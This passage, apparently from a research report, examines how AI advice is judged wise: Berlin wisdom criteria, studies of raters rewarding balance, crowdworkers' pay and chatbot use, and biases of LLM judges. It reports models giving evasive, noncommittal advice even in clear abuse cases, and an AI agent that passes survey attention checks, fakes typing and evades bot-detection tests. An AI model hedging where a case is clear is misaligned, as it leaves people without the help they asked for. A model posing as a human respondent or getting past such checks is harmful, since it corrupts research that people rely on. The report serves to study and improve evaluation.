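| Attention to life context | 2 | 2 | Both barely connect Joyce's age and history with her choice |
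| Value relativism | 2 | 3 | A never asks what Joyce values, and B says people differ but not how this affects her plan |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4 | 2 | A plans for a new partner and for children who aren't coping |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.8 | |

Neither answer is wise by this standard, and one more point for B on any criterion would make their scores equal. It is less clear whether the criteria favour answers like B, because the manual can be read in two ways.

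On a first reading, answers that present many perspectives do well under the Berlin criteria. Raters don't score the decision itself, and for Staudinger and colleagues, an ideal answer on value relativism describes a variety of goals and solutions and avoids the impression that only one is possible. Of the three practice answers, the low-scoring one has the most decisive speaker, who says that one should make a decision and stick to it. Each rater scores only one criterion, so a rater for value relativism has no reason to take off points because the speaker never decides.

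The second reading starts from the manual's requirements for top marks. An ideal speaker picks the relatively best solution, given the values of the people involved. They don't avoid decisions out of resignation, and they know that dwelling on some uncertainties only leads to stagnation. For procedural knowledge, an answer can earn 7 points with a single option if it gives satisfactory reasons for leaving out the others. Different perspectives must come from constructive thinking and not be presented "simply in the form of a list".

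At the top of the scale, the practice answers support the second reading. The high-scoring speaker says a solution requires priorities and then sets some. The middle speaker, who earns 3 or 4 points, goes back and forth between the children and the business and ends by saying Joyce should do what she likes most. That is close to B's advice to listen to her heart.

Under the Berlin criteria, an indiscriminately balanced answer can reach the middle of the scale but does not earn a high overall score. On value relativism, an answer that covers the other aspects thoroughly can get a 7, the full mark, without recognizing that some values are non-negotiable. A speaker could therefore get that mark without showing that they know where tolerance should end.

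### Whether raters reward balance

The best-known early evidence comes from Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. They had ChatGPT, using GPT-4, answer 50 questions from ten advice columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. Each of 404 participants read one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's, without knowing who had written them, and said which was more balanced, complete, empathetic, helpful and better overall. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answers on all five measures, choosing them about 70 to 85 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice*.

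ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long as the columnists', but it also won in a second survey of 401 people, in which the lengths matched. Participants could not reliably tell which answer came from a computer. Even so, 77 per cent in the first survey and 85 per cent in the second would rather have a person answer a question of their own.

The study doesn't show that people preferred ChatGPT's answers *because* they were balanced. The same participants judged both qualities, so some may have called an answer balanced because they liked it. Howe and colleagues also didn't ask whether a question called for balance. If a columnist rightly told a reader to stop lending money to a dishonest cousin, calling ChatGPT's answer "more balanced" could have been a criticism. The study also tested a model from 2023. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a later study of a Swedish advice column,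 licensed clinicians rated GPT-4's advice as comparable or superior to the experts', but they judged scientific quality and empathy rather than balance.

People's impressions of balance can be unreliable. Cheng and colleagues found that, in written comments, 7 per cent of participants who had used a sycophantic chatbot called it objective or balanced, compared with 8 per cent of those who had used a critical one, which was not a significant difference. Few participants mentioned balance, but those who did apparently couldn't tell a chatbot that took their side from one that didn't.

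Stray and colleagues ran the largest recent test, although it concerns politics. They asked 7,434 Americans about issues such as abortion and gun control and had them rate AI answers without knowing which model had written them. Some answers argued for one side. Balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. The table shows average approval from 0 to 1. The last column is calculated from the other two, giving both sides equal weight.

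| Answer | Raters on the conservative side | Raters on the liberal side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Each side approved most of the answer that argued for its own view, but the balanced answer has the highest average. With these figures, it would stay ahead until about 78 per cent of the panel were on the same side. A panel can therefore reward balance even if most of its members prefer another answer. If half the raters think Joyce should keep the business and half think she should move, an answer that offends neither half may get the highest average for the same reason, whatever the facts of her case.

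The raters did not always accept balanced answers. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for balanced answers than for the answer that took their side. Raters seldom disliked balanced answers, but when they did, they complained more often than usual that the answers were unclear and that they treated a one-sided question as if it had two sides. There was also a hint in the Wharton experiment on The Ethicist that lay readers rate abstract advice lower when they want a clear direction.

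Models don't always hedge. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that people were often undecided about which patient should receive a kidney, while models rarely were. A model may choose readily when asked to pick a patient but still hedge when it writes a letter of advice.

None of these experiments took the same piece of personal advice and varied only how evenly it weighed the options. They make it plausible that raters reward balance, but they don't show how often raters do so when balance is out of place.

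### Three checks and a pair of cases

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues recommend tests designed to show that a model's reasoning is hollow. One such test for advice would check whether the model stops giving balanced answers when the case clearly favors one side.

Suppose Joyce writes two letters. In the first, her son has asked her to live with him for a year. He could afford a nanny but thinks the children would be happier with their grandmother, and Joyce has savings. The second letter is the same except for one added sentence: "The last time I stayed with him, he hit me and took away my phone."

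Each rater reads one letter with the reply to it and marks how strongly the reply favours moving in, from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly in favour). Three invented advisers might get these marks:

| Adviser | First letter | Second letter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives both sides equal weight | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Always tells parents to live apart from grown children | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the assault into account | 5 | 0 | 5 |

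A rater who saw only the replies to the first letter could not tell the first adviser from the third. The second adviser is right about the second letter, but only by luck. Both original answers would fail as replies to the second letter. B would warn a woman whose son has hit her about "tension over routines and privacy". A would still tell her to keep her business, but would also send her to his house for two weeks. A good reply would tell her not to stay there and ask whether the children are safe. It could still leave open how she should help them.

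van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, ran something like this check on a large scale. He gave four models 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice and compared their replies with the top-voted comments. He counted words such as "leave" and "divorce" against words such as "stay" and "communicate", and calculated the share that pointed towards leaving. He then picked out 153 posts on which at least 70 per cent of the comments leaned that way, typically because of abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety.

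| Adviser | All posts | Posts with strong agreement on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |

In one post, a woman's husband monitors her phone and times her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start planning to leave him. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

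Van Nuenen's figures support a weaker claim than his conclusion that the models are cautious however clear the situation is. Every model moved towards leaving on the clearer posts, by 14 to 20 points, though the Reddit comments moved by 29. That gap was bound to widen somewhat, because he selected those posts for having comments that favoured leaving. He also chose inexpensive models rather than the most capable ones. Van Nuenen doesn't treat the forum's advice as the correct answer, because its voters like bluntness. The models may have partly passed the check, since their answers did shift in lopsided cases, though perhaps not far enough.

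The second check is to add a decisive fact and see whether the weights change. Answer A's main reason for keeping the business is that Joyce could hardly reopen it. If her landlord offers to hold the shop for six months and her customers promise to wait, that reason becomes much weaker, and a new reply should give more weight to moving in. Researchers should also try adding an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the shop door. If the reply changes just as much, the change comes from the added text and not from the importance of the fact.

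*Discerning What Matters* (2025) explains why ordinary tests miss this. They usually present cases with the moral features already highlighted, and seldom test whether a model can identify when it needs more information. Models generally did better than non-experts on these cases, but the study warns that the results may greatly overestimate the models' skill, because they didn't have to separate the morally relevant details from irrelevant ones.

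The third check is whether the answer says what would settle the choice. It has to name something Joyce can find out and say what she should do in either event, such as "Ask your son whether he would still want you there if he had a good nanny. If not, keep the business and help him pay for one." "It depends on your priorities" doesn't pass. Answer A partly passes because it tells her to think again if the children are not coping. Answer B tells her to talk to her son, but not what to ask him or how his reply should affect her plan.

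This is the easiest of the three checks to fake, since a chatbot can learn to end every answer with an "if". Researchers can catch the faking by supplying the fact the chatbot asked for. If it said its advice depended entirely on the son's wishes, they can reply that he would prefer a nanny and see whether the advice takes this into account. A model whose reasons are disconnected from its choices, like some of those in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, may fail this test.

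### In defence of leaving the choice open

An adviser who has read one letter from Joyce knows very little about her. She may have left out the most important fact, and her son might tell the story differently. Van Nuenen raises the same concern about the blunt advice on Reddit, where strangers hear one side, can't check whether leaving is possible and rarely learn what happened next. A chatbot is in a similar position with far more people. If it told everyone in Joyce's situation to keep the business, it would be wrong about everyone who should have moved. On this view, B is more honest than A, because A's confident advice rests on guesses about her money and her son.

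This is a good argument against A's confidence, but a weaker one for B. An adviser who lacks facts can ask Joyce for them, or can give advice that depends on them and let her fill in what she knows. Both approaches leave the choice with her and are more useful than an unweighted list of considerations. When Joyce has already given the decisive fact, as in the second letter, the adviser can't claim not to know it. If two options are still equally good after all the questions, the adviser should say so and explain why, so that Joyce can stop looking for a reason to prefer one.

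## Pay, time pressure and AI use among crowdworkers

Raters have to read carefully to tell useful balance from indiscriminate balance. Many of the raters in the experiments described so far were crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks on websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Their pay may not cover the time this takes, and some crowdworkers now get their answers from a chatbot.

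### How a crowdworker meets a rating task

Researchers first decide who may see the task. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study in which people labelled quotations about vaccination, admitted only native English speakers in the United States or Britain who had attended college and had an approval rating of at least 95 per cent. This rating is the share of a worker's past submissions that researchers accepted. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) required a rating of more than 98 per cent for a survey about drones. That threshold excludes a worker who has had two of 100 submissions rejected.

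Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that researchers on Prolific approved more than 99 per cent of the submissions they ruled on. But a worker who depends on a high rating still has a reason to avoid answers that might look careless, including unusual ones. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) reports that people did better work when they had to guess what would be accepted than when their base pay was guaranteed. When workers rate wisdom, some of that extra effort may go into guessing what the researcher wants.

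Attention checks, such as an instruction to tick "disagree" on a certain line, catch people who don't read the questions but miss those who read the questions and skim the advice.

Test questions affect the judgment more directly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* took its test questions from quotations on which earlier raters had agreed closely. That makes sense for deciding whether a quotation is about family. But if most early raters preferred Answer B, the warm reply that never tells Joyce what to do, a test question with B as the correct choice would exclude the workers who had noticed that fault.

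Paying a bonus for agreement has a similar effect. Suppose a worker thinks A is wiser but is 80 per cent sure that most others will choose B. If the bonus for matching the majority is 10 cents, choosing B earns 8 cents on average and choosing A earns 2. If workers all reason this way, their ratings will agree closely, whatever they think of the advice.

### What 30 cents buys

Suppose a worker who reads 240 words a minute is paid 30 cents to compare two 400-word answers. The researcher set that price aiming for a wage of $12 an hour.

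> Reading time: 800 ÷ 240 ≈ 3.3 minutes
>
> Time paid for: $0.30 ÷ $12 per hour = 0.025 hours = 1.5 minutes

The worker can read 360 words in 1.5 minutes, which isn't enough to finish the first answer. Someone who reads both answers in full earns $5.40 an hour, while someone who picks one after reading the first 100 words of each earns about $21.60. Fair pay for reading both answers would be 67 cents, not counting the time to read Joyce's letter or think about it.

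Reported rates are often better than this, but tasks tend to take longer than planned. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a survey designed to take five minutes, or $15 an hour. Workers they did not suspect of using AI took a median of 6.2 minutes, which lowers the rate to about $12. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, paid $1 for a survey that took people 8.2 minutes on average, or about $7.30 an hour. The MTurk workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) gave a median of $12 as the lowest hourly rate they would accept.

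Time can be short even when the pay is reasonable. Terwiesch and Meincke's online participants spent a little under three minutes on each pair of answers from GPT-4 and Appiah. At 240 words a minute, reading the answers alone takes at least 2.5 minutes. That left about 20 seconds to read the letter and choose, so many participants probably skimmed.

### Whether more pay or time improves the ratings

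Studies disagree on whether higher pay improves the quality of crdowdworkers' work. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) cites some in which it improved the data, one in which it helped only up to a point, and others in which it made no difference to quality. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), a £3 bonus for accuracy on top of £4.50 base pay improved the work but made it slower. Workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives* said that higher pay made them try harder, though one warned that very high rates make people rush to finish as many items as possible before others take them.

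These findings concern accuracy, general data quality or reported effort, so they don't show that better-paid people are better at recognising wise advice. Researchers also need a correct answer to check against before they can pay for accuracy. If they use the majority's choice instead, they create the incentive to conform described above.

Giving raters more time may not help much either. Slowing down did not clearly help the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators were misled even though they used all the time they had. Raters need time to read both answers to compare them properly, but having that time doesn't ensure that they judge well.

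Researchers could test this by randomly assigning workers to earn 30 or 67 cents per comparison, and to have a minimum reading time or none. If the better-paid workers were better at marking down copies with a planted fault, the higher pay would have improved their judgment. If they only wrote longer comments, it would have increased their effort without improving their judgment.

### From pasted summaries to AI agents

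Many crowdworkers began using AI to save time soon after ChatGPT appeared. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked MTurk workers to summarise abstracts and looked for signs of AI in their keystrokes and texts. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model. This figure is now dated, since Amazon closed MTurk permanently on September 30, 2026. It also comes from summarising, a task that chatbots do well.

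*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, PNAS) described a more serious possibility, that an AI agent could complete a whole survey without human help. Westwood built one using OpenAI's model o4-mini. It took on an invented age, education and income, kept track of its earlier answers, and typed letter by letter with occasional typos. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Completing a survey cost about five cents and might pay $1.50.

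Westwood also found that the agent could infer what a study was meant to show. In one experiment, people's support for a military strike had been about 9 percentage points higher when the target was a non-democracy than when it was a democracy. In the agent's answers, the gap was about 34 points. The model may instead lean more strongly than people do towards the usual view. Either explanation is a problem for a study that compares a chatbot with an advice columnist, because if the agent's answers lean towards the result the researchers seem to expect, the researchers will think they have confirmed it.

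Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that checks identities and watches for suspicious patterns over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. PNAS rejected their reply, and two of the five authors have ties to Prolific, but their distinction is sound. Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not show how many agents are taking surveys.

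### Measurements from 2026

Three of the newest studies measured different things, which explains much of the gap between their results.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Workers who probably used AI for written answers | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Respondents who failed at least one of five tests for AI agents | 6% | 41% |
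| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT contributed to an answer | 1% | Not studied |

Xu and Malkin looked mainly for people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere. They had only about 50 workers per group, so 8 per cent is four people. They collected their data in the summer of 2025, before agents that operate a web browser were widely available.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4 per cent failed. The failure rate on Prolific was not significantly different. Some tests checked for unusually fast or uniform typing, and others used instructions in invisible text that only a program would read. The tests caught every commercial agent working on its own. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that escaped detection, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

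A Prolific-funded preprint found even fewer agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders check its detection tool. The low figure is more credible because Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found little sign of agents on Prolific using their own tests.

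These tests can miss a person who asks a chatbot for help with one question. Sehgal and colleagues measured such help directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of 712,930 Prolific submissions. About 68 per cent of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1 per cent of submissions. Their overall use of chatbots on studies may be higher, because 76.5 per cent also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not collect. But weekly ChatGPT users probably get its help more often than the average worker does.

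About 55 per cent of the assisted submissions included AI content for subjective answers such as preferences and evaluations, and about 53 per cent included it for choices, ratings or other answers in a fixed format. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions, so it would miss a worker who asked ChatGPT which of two replies to Joyce was wiser and then selected that reply.

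Workers also faced little risk of rejection for using AI. Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 where the study's instructions clearly prohibited AI.

### Why a model's rating is worse than a random one

When workers click at random, their choices split about evenly between two answers, which shrinks the winner's lead but rarely reverses it in a large panel. Random clicking also lowers agreement among workers, a sign to researchers that something is wrong.

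Workers who paste the same two answers into the same model will mostly get the same verdict, so averaging their ratings doesn't remove the model's errors. In the invented example below, any two members of a panel of ten agree on 60 per cent of comparisons, unless both use the model, in which case they agree on 95 per cent. The last column covers a comparison in which 60 per cent of people prefer the wiser answer and the model picks the other.

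| Panel | Average agreement between raters | Expected votes for the wiser answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 60% | 60% |
| Six people and four random clickers | 53% | 56% |
| Six people and four users of one model | 65% | 36% |

The third panel looks the most reliable and picks the wrong answer. Four in ten is about the share that failed the tests for AI agents on MTurk. At the 1 per cent that Sehgal and colleagues found, the damage would usually be small, but 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. If a rating project lets people do as many comparisons as they like, one of these heavy AI users could supply a large part of the data.

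In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users gave written answers that were more alike than other people's, as the example assumes. But only 67 per cent of them passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91 per cent of the others, perhaps because they used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly on the rest. Some AI use therefore adds random noise as well.

To see whether AI use affected ratings, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked respondents at the end of their survey how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among respondents who failed the AI tests and 1.04 among those who passed. The researchers take this as evidence that AI answers can shift a result, but some of those who failed may use AI and sincerely see nothing wrong with it.

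If a crowdworker submits a model's rating as their own, researchers will take it as independent human support, possibly for an answer that the same model wrote. The model's rating might be better than a hurried person's, but researchers who want model ratings can collect them directly, allow for the biases of model judges and report what they did.

### What the countermeasures cost and whom they exclude

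The costs below are rough illustrations for 1,000 comparisons of two 400-word answers. Raters earn $12 an hour and spend 3.3 minutes reading per comparison, and the cost of each countermeasure is added to that hourly pay. A written reason takes one more minute, a supervisor costs $30 an hour and watches one rater at a time, and vetting means testing 100 applicants for half an hour each.

| Countermeasure | Cost | People it may exclude |
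|---|---|---|
| None (30 cents per comparison) | $300 | Careful readers who can't afford to work for $5.40 an hour |
| Hourly pay | $667 | Nobody directly, though a fixed budget buys fewer raters |
| Written reasons | $867 | Slow typists, and people who write poorly or in a second language |
| Small vetted panel | $1,267 | Newcomers, and people with unusual views if the test rewards agreement |
| Supervised sessions | $2,333 | People without a private room, a camera or regular free hours |

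Hourly pay removes the reward for skimming, but it doesn't stop workers from using chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use on better-paid tasks, even after adjusting for how long the tasks took. Those tasks may have been harder, so this doesn't show that higher pay caused the extra AI use. Long completion times also don't prove that workers read carefully. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of 10 minutes, somewhat longer than other workers.

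Asking workers to explain their answers used to be a good check, because simple bots couldn't do it. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* notes that language models may have changed this. On one of Xu and Malkin's questions, suspected AI answers covered a median of four themes, while other answers covered only one. A researcher who kept the workers with the fullest reasons would therefore tend to keep those who had used a chatbot. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk didn't solve the problem, because 29 per cent of workers then gave irrelevant answers or wrote only "yes" or "no".

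Harder tests can exclude real people. Westwood warns that they may filter out people with less education and non-native speakers. Some of the tests that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried had failure rates above 16 per cent among people who took them in person. A panel chosen this way might lack the readers who would notice that advice is too complicated to follow.

In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) consider live sessions, in which participants answer aloud over a video call, the most secure option, but they note the demands on staff and the risk to privacy. Live sessions would also help with human fraud. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman reports that many apparent bots are people abroad with little English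 who take surveys for the money. However, raters in a live session may hesitate to call a kind answer useless because they are being watched.

A vetted panel is the best value if it rates a lot of advice, because researchers pay for the vetting only once. Training its members to avoid rating errors would add about five hours per person, far less than the full Berlin training. Vetting could also reduce AI use, because a few workers account for most of it. Excluding the heaviest 5 per cent of users would have cut the share of AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data from 1 to 0.4 per cent, although researchers would have to identify those users in advance.

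The vetting test should score applicants on finding planted faults rather than on agreeing with the majority, so that people with unusual but defensible views can pass. Applicants could use a chatbot to find many of these faults, so they should take the test under supervision. Supervision would add only $150 if one supervisor watched ten applicants at a time. Researchers could repeat a few supervised comparisons later in the project. If a rater's choices match a chatbot's much more closely without supervision than with it, the rater has probably been asking the chatbot for help.

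## Language models as judges of advice

Some crowdworkers already pass off a chatbot's ratings as their own, but researchers can also openly use a language model to rate advice. An LLM judge is cheap and isn't affected by fatigue. But its mistakes are harder to notice than a careless worker's, because it repeats them from one answer to the next and other models often make the same ones.

### From prompt to verdict

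The researcher first writes a prompt containing the advice-seeker's question, the answer, the criteria and the format of the verdict. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a test of answers to mental-health questions, used a typical prompt. The model had to give, without explanation, an overall rating from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), separate ratings of empathy, specificity, factual consistency and toxicity, and a yes or no on whether the answer gave medical advice that only a professional should give.

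A judge can instead go through a rubric point by point, as in *MoReBench*, or choose between two answers. The order of the answers can affect its choice, so researchers run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. If the judge picks whichever of Joyce's two answers comes first, they record a tie.

Researchers may also combine several models. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a jury of three or more LLM judges. The jury's rating is the majority vote on yes-or-no questions and the average on rating scales. Finally, researchers compare the judge's ratings with people's ratings on a sample of answers. If the two agree well enough, the judge rates the remaining answers alone.

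### Speed, patience and broad knowledge

The 100 mental-health professionals in *CounselBench* took a median of 82 minutes to rate 20 answers each. At that pace, the whole panel needed about 137 hours. Most of the LLM judges finished in under an hour.

If researchers give a language model each answer in a new prompt, a very good answer can't make it score the next one more strictly, which is one of the errors Berlin raters train to avoid. Researchers can also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero, so that it gives the same answer nearly the same score each time. A single model has some information about nannies' contracts, small-business debt and grieving children, while a human panel would need a lawyer, an accountant and a psychologist.

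Some results are encouraging. The 2026 paper on juries cites a study by Bedi and colleagues in which three models, judging a wide range of medical tasks, agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, mentions a judge of clinical notes that agreed with people about as well as human annotators did. But a clinical note can be checked against the patient's record, and there is no such record for checking advice to Joyce.

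### Position, length and the judge's own text

Zheng and colleagues (2023) and Panickssery and colleagues (2024) were among the first to document that LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position or length, or because they wrote it. Position bias is the easiest of these to deal with, by swapping the order of the answers or scoring each one alone.

To prevent self-preference, researchers can stop a model from judging its own answers. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) did this when comparing four LLM judges with three clinical experts on answers written by nine models and a human. This rule doesn't help if judges favour machine-written text in general.

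*CounselBench* offers mixed evidence on whether language models favor their own answers or AI text in general. GPT-4 rated Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers above its own, so its self-preference can't have been very strong. But when Li and colleagues asked the judges to copy out incorrect sentences, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 46 of the 75 that at least two professionals had flagged in human therapists' answers and none of the 27 they had flagged in AI models' answers. GPT-5 found 29 of the 75 and 8 of the 27, a much smaller difference. Gemini's result is what a preference for AI text would produce, though the therapists' mistakes may have been more obvious.

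### Clinicians and LLM judges on the same answers

Li and colleagues built *CounselBench* from 100 questions on CounselChat, a website where therapists answer questions from the public. They collected four answers to each question: the therapist's answer with the most votes and one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Five professionals rated every answer without knowing who had written it, and nine LLM judges rated the same answers.

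The professionals agreed well with one another (alphas from 0.72 to 0.83). They rated Llama's answers 4.29 out of 5 overall, GPT-4's 3.28, Gemini's 3.26 and the therapists' 2.60. Most LLM judges scored the answers higher than the professionals did, and many gave the models' answers perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual consistency. On toxicity, which covers dismissive and stigmatising language as well as abuse, the LLM judges gave almost every answer the best possible score.

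Seven of the nine models found none of the 111 sentences that at least two of the five professionals had flagged as toxic. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, did best, finding three. This standard is loose, because up to three of the professionals may have seen nothing wrong with a flagged sentence. Telling the models to give scores without explanations may also have made them worse judges. Even so, a developer who relied on their toxicity scores would have missed nearly all of the flagged sentences.

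Li and colleagues also stress that every LLM judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4, whereas the professionals ranked Gemini last among the models. This is weak evidence against the LLM judges, because the professionals' scores for Gemini and GPT-4 differed by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

In the second part of the study, ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to draw out six faults, such as naming a specific medication or making unsupported assumptions. Nine models answered them, and professionals marked whether each answer had the targeted fault. The LLM judges then did the same task, given a definition and an example of each fault.

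Their accuracy ranged from 63 to 74 per cent. A judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 74 per cent of the time, because only about 26 per cent of the answers had the fault. The study's other measure, F1, combines the share of a judge's flags that are correct with the share of faults it finds. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.50, while a judge that flagged every answer would have scored about 0.42. But a single professional labelled each answer, and the study doesn't report how often two would have agreed, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may have been defensible.

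Badawi and colleagues found a similar leniency. Their judges rated empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the clinical experts did on a 5-point scale. Being equally lenient towards every model doesn't change their ranking, and the judges ranked the nine models much as the experts did on guidance, meaning clear next steps (ICCs from 0.85 to 0.95). They agreed with the experts far less on safety (0.26 to 0.69), partly because the experts gave every model between 4.46 and 4.96, so there was little difference between the models to detect.

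These rankings compare averages over 1,000 conversations. On individual answers, the judges' scores for guidance typically differed from the experts' by about a point. A judge can therefore be good enough to choose between two chatbots but not to decide which of two letters Joyce should receive.

Judges may also reward advisers for avoiding difficult subjects. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) tested 19 AI counsellors on clients who resisted help. An LLM judge scored general-purpose models highest, although they mostly responded to resistance by giving information and asking questions rather than addressing it. The study concludes that LLM judges favour fluency and avoidance. But the general-purpose models' clients also stayed cooperative in more than 70 per cent of turns, while specialised counsellors met with more argument and denial, so the gentle approach may have deserved some of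 its marks. A judge that favours avoidance would probably rate Answer B highly, because it never tells Joyce anything she might not want to hear.

### Psychological depth in stories

Researchers know how well a model judge agrees with people only on the texts they have checked. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (September 2026) shows how badly a judge can do on other texts. It measured the psychological depth of short stories by their authenticity, empathy, engagement, narrative complexity, and the emotion they provoke.

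The researchers began with 97 stories that people had already rated. They drew examples for the prompts from a fifth of these and used the rest to compare several versions of a judge, built on Llama and Qwen models. No version was best at rating every quality, so they combined them, using the best one for each. The combined judge's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.646.

Next, they had newer models write 60 pairs of stories from 20 premises. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, and the other from an older or more basic model by the same company. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story, and chose the better one on each quality and overall. The judge scored each story separately from 1 to 5, and the story with the higher average won.

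| Reasoning model and its rival | Readers' overall votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 84 of 140 (60%) | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 88 of 140 (63%) | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 60 of 140 (43%) | 19 of 20 |
| All pairs | 232 of 420 (55%) | 59 of 60 |

Pairs of readers agreed only 53.8 per cent of the time on average, hardly more than chance (alpha of 0.07). Alpha had been about 0.72 on the original stories, which differed much more in quality.

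The table exaggerates the contrast a little, because it compares single votes with final decisions. If each reader had a 60 per cent chance of choosing GPT-5's story, a majority of seven would choose it in about 14 pairs out of 20. The judge chose it in all 20. Readers had a modest preference for GPT-5, although the study describes them as being at chance. That description fits only their agreement with one another and the DeepSeek pairs. The judge therefore exaggerated the readers' preference in the GPT pairs, and in the DeepSeek pairs it almost always chose the stories that readers, if anything, liked less.

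The judge gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.70), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. The researchers suspect that the judge was responding to style. Style can't be the whole explanation, because readers also tended to prefer stories with shorter sentences, and the two DeepSeek models hardly differed in sentence length. Longer stories scored slightly lower on four of the five qualities, so the judge didn't simply reward length, though all the stories had between 400 and 600 words. Self-preference is also unlikely, since neither Llama nor Qwen had written any of the stories.

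Whatever the cause, the first set of stories could easily have hidden it. Suppose a judge gives half a point too much to stories in a certain style. It will still pick the better story when the gap in quality is two points, but when the gap is a tenth of a point, it will nearly always pick the story in that style. So a high correlation on easy cases is poor evidence of how well a judge does on hard ones.

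The study can't show that closeness alone caused the failure, because the newer models also write differently from the 2023 models that supplied some of the original stories. The 0.646 may also have been too high from the start, since the researchers measured it on the same stories they had used to choose the judge. In each case, the remedy is to have people rate a sample of the comparisons the judge will make.

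### Inferred thinking traces

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to improve LLM judges by supplying the reasons behind human ratings. Raters rarely write these down, so the researchers had a reasoning model reconstruct them. The model read the instructions that the human raters had used, then made 16 attempts to reason its way to a score for each text. The researchers kept the first attempt whose score matched the human one and used its reasoning, which they call an inferred thinking trace, as a stand-in for the rater's.

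They used the traces to train small models to write out such reasoning before giving a score. For models that outsiders can't retrain, they summarised the traces into a more detailed rubric. They measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Repair | Tau before | Tau after |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small model on traces | 0.197 | 0.281 |
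| Rewriting the rubric for four large models | 0.316 | 0.361 |

These are averages over eight tasks, including judging the quality of essays, translations and chatbot answers. Training on the scores without the traces didn't help (0.191), so the reasoning contributed something. But the gains are modest. With the new rubric, a judge and people put about 68 pairs in 100 in the same order, ignoring ties, up from 66. Training on traces made the small model much worse at judging how engaging a story is, the most subjective of the tasks (from 0.275 to 0.048).

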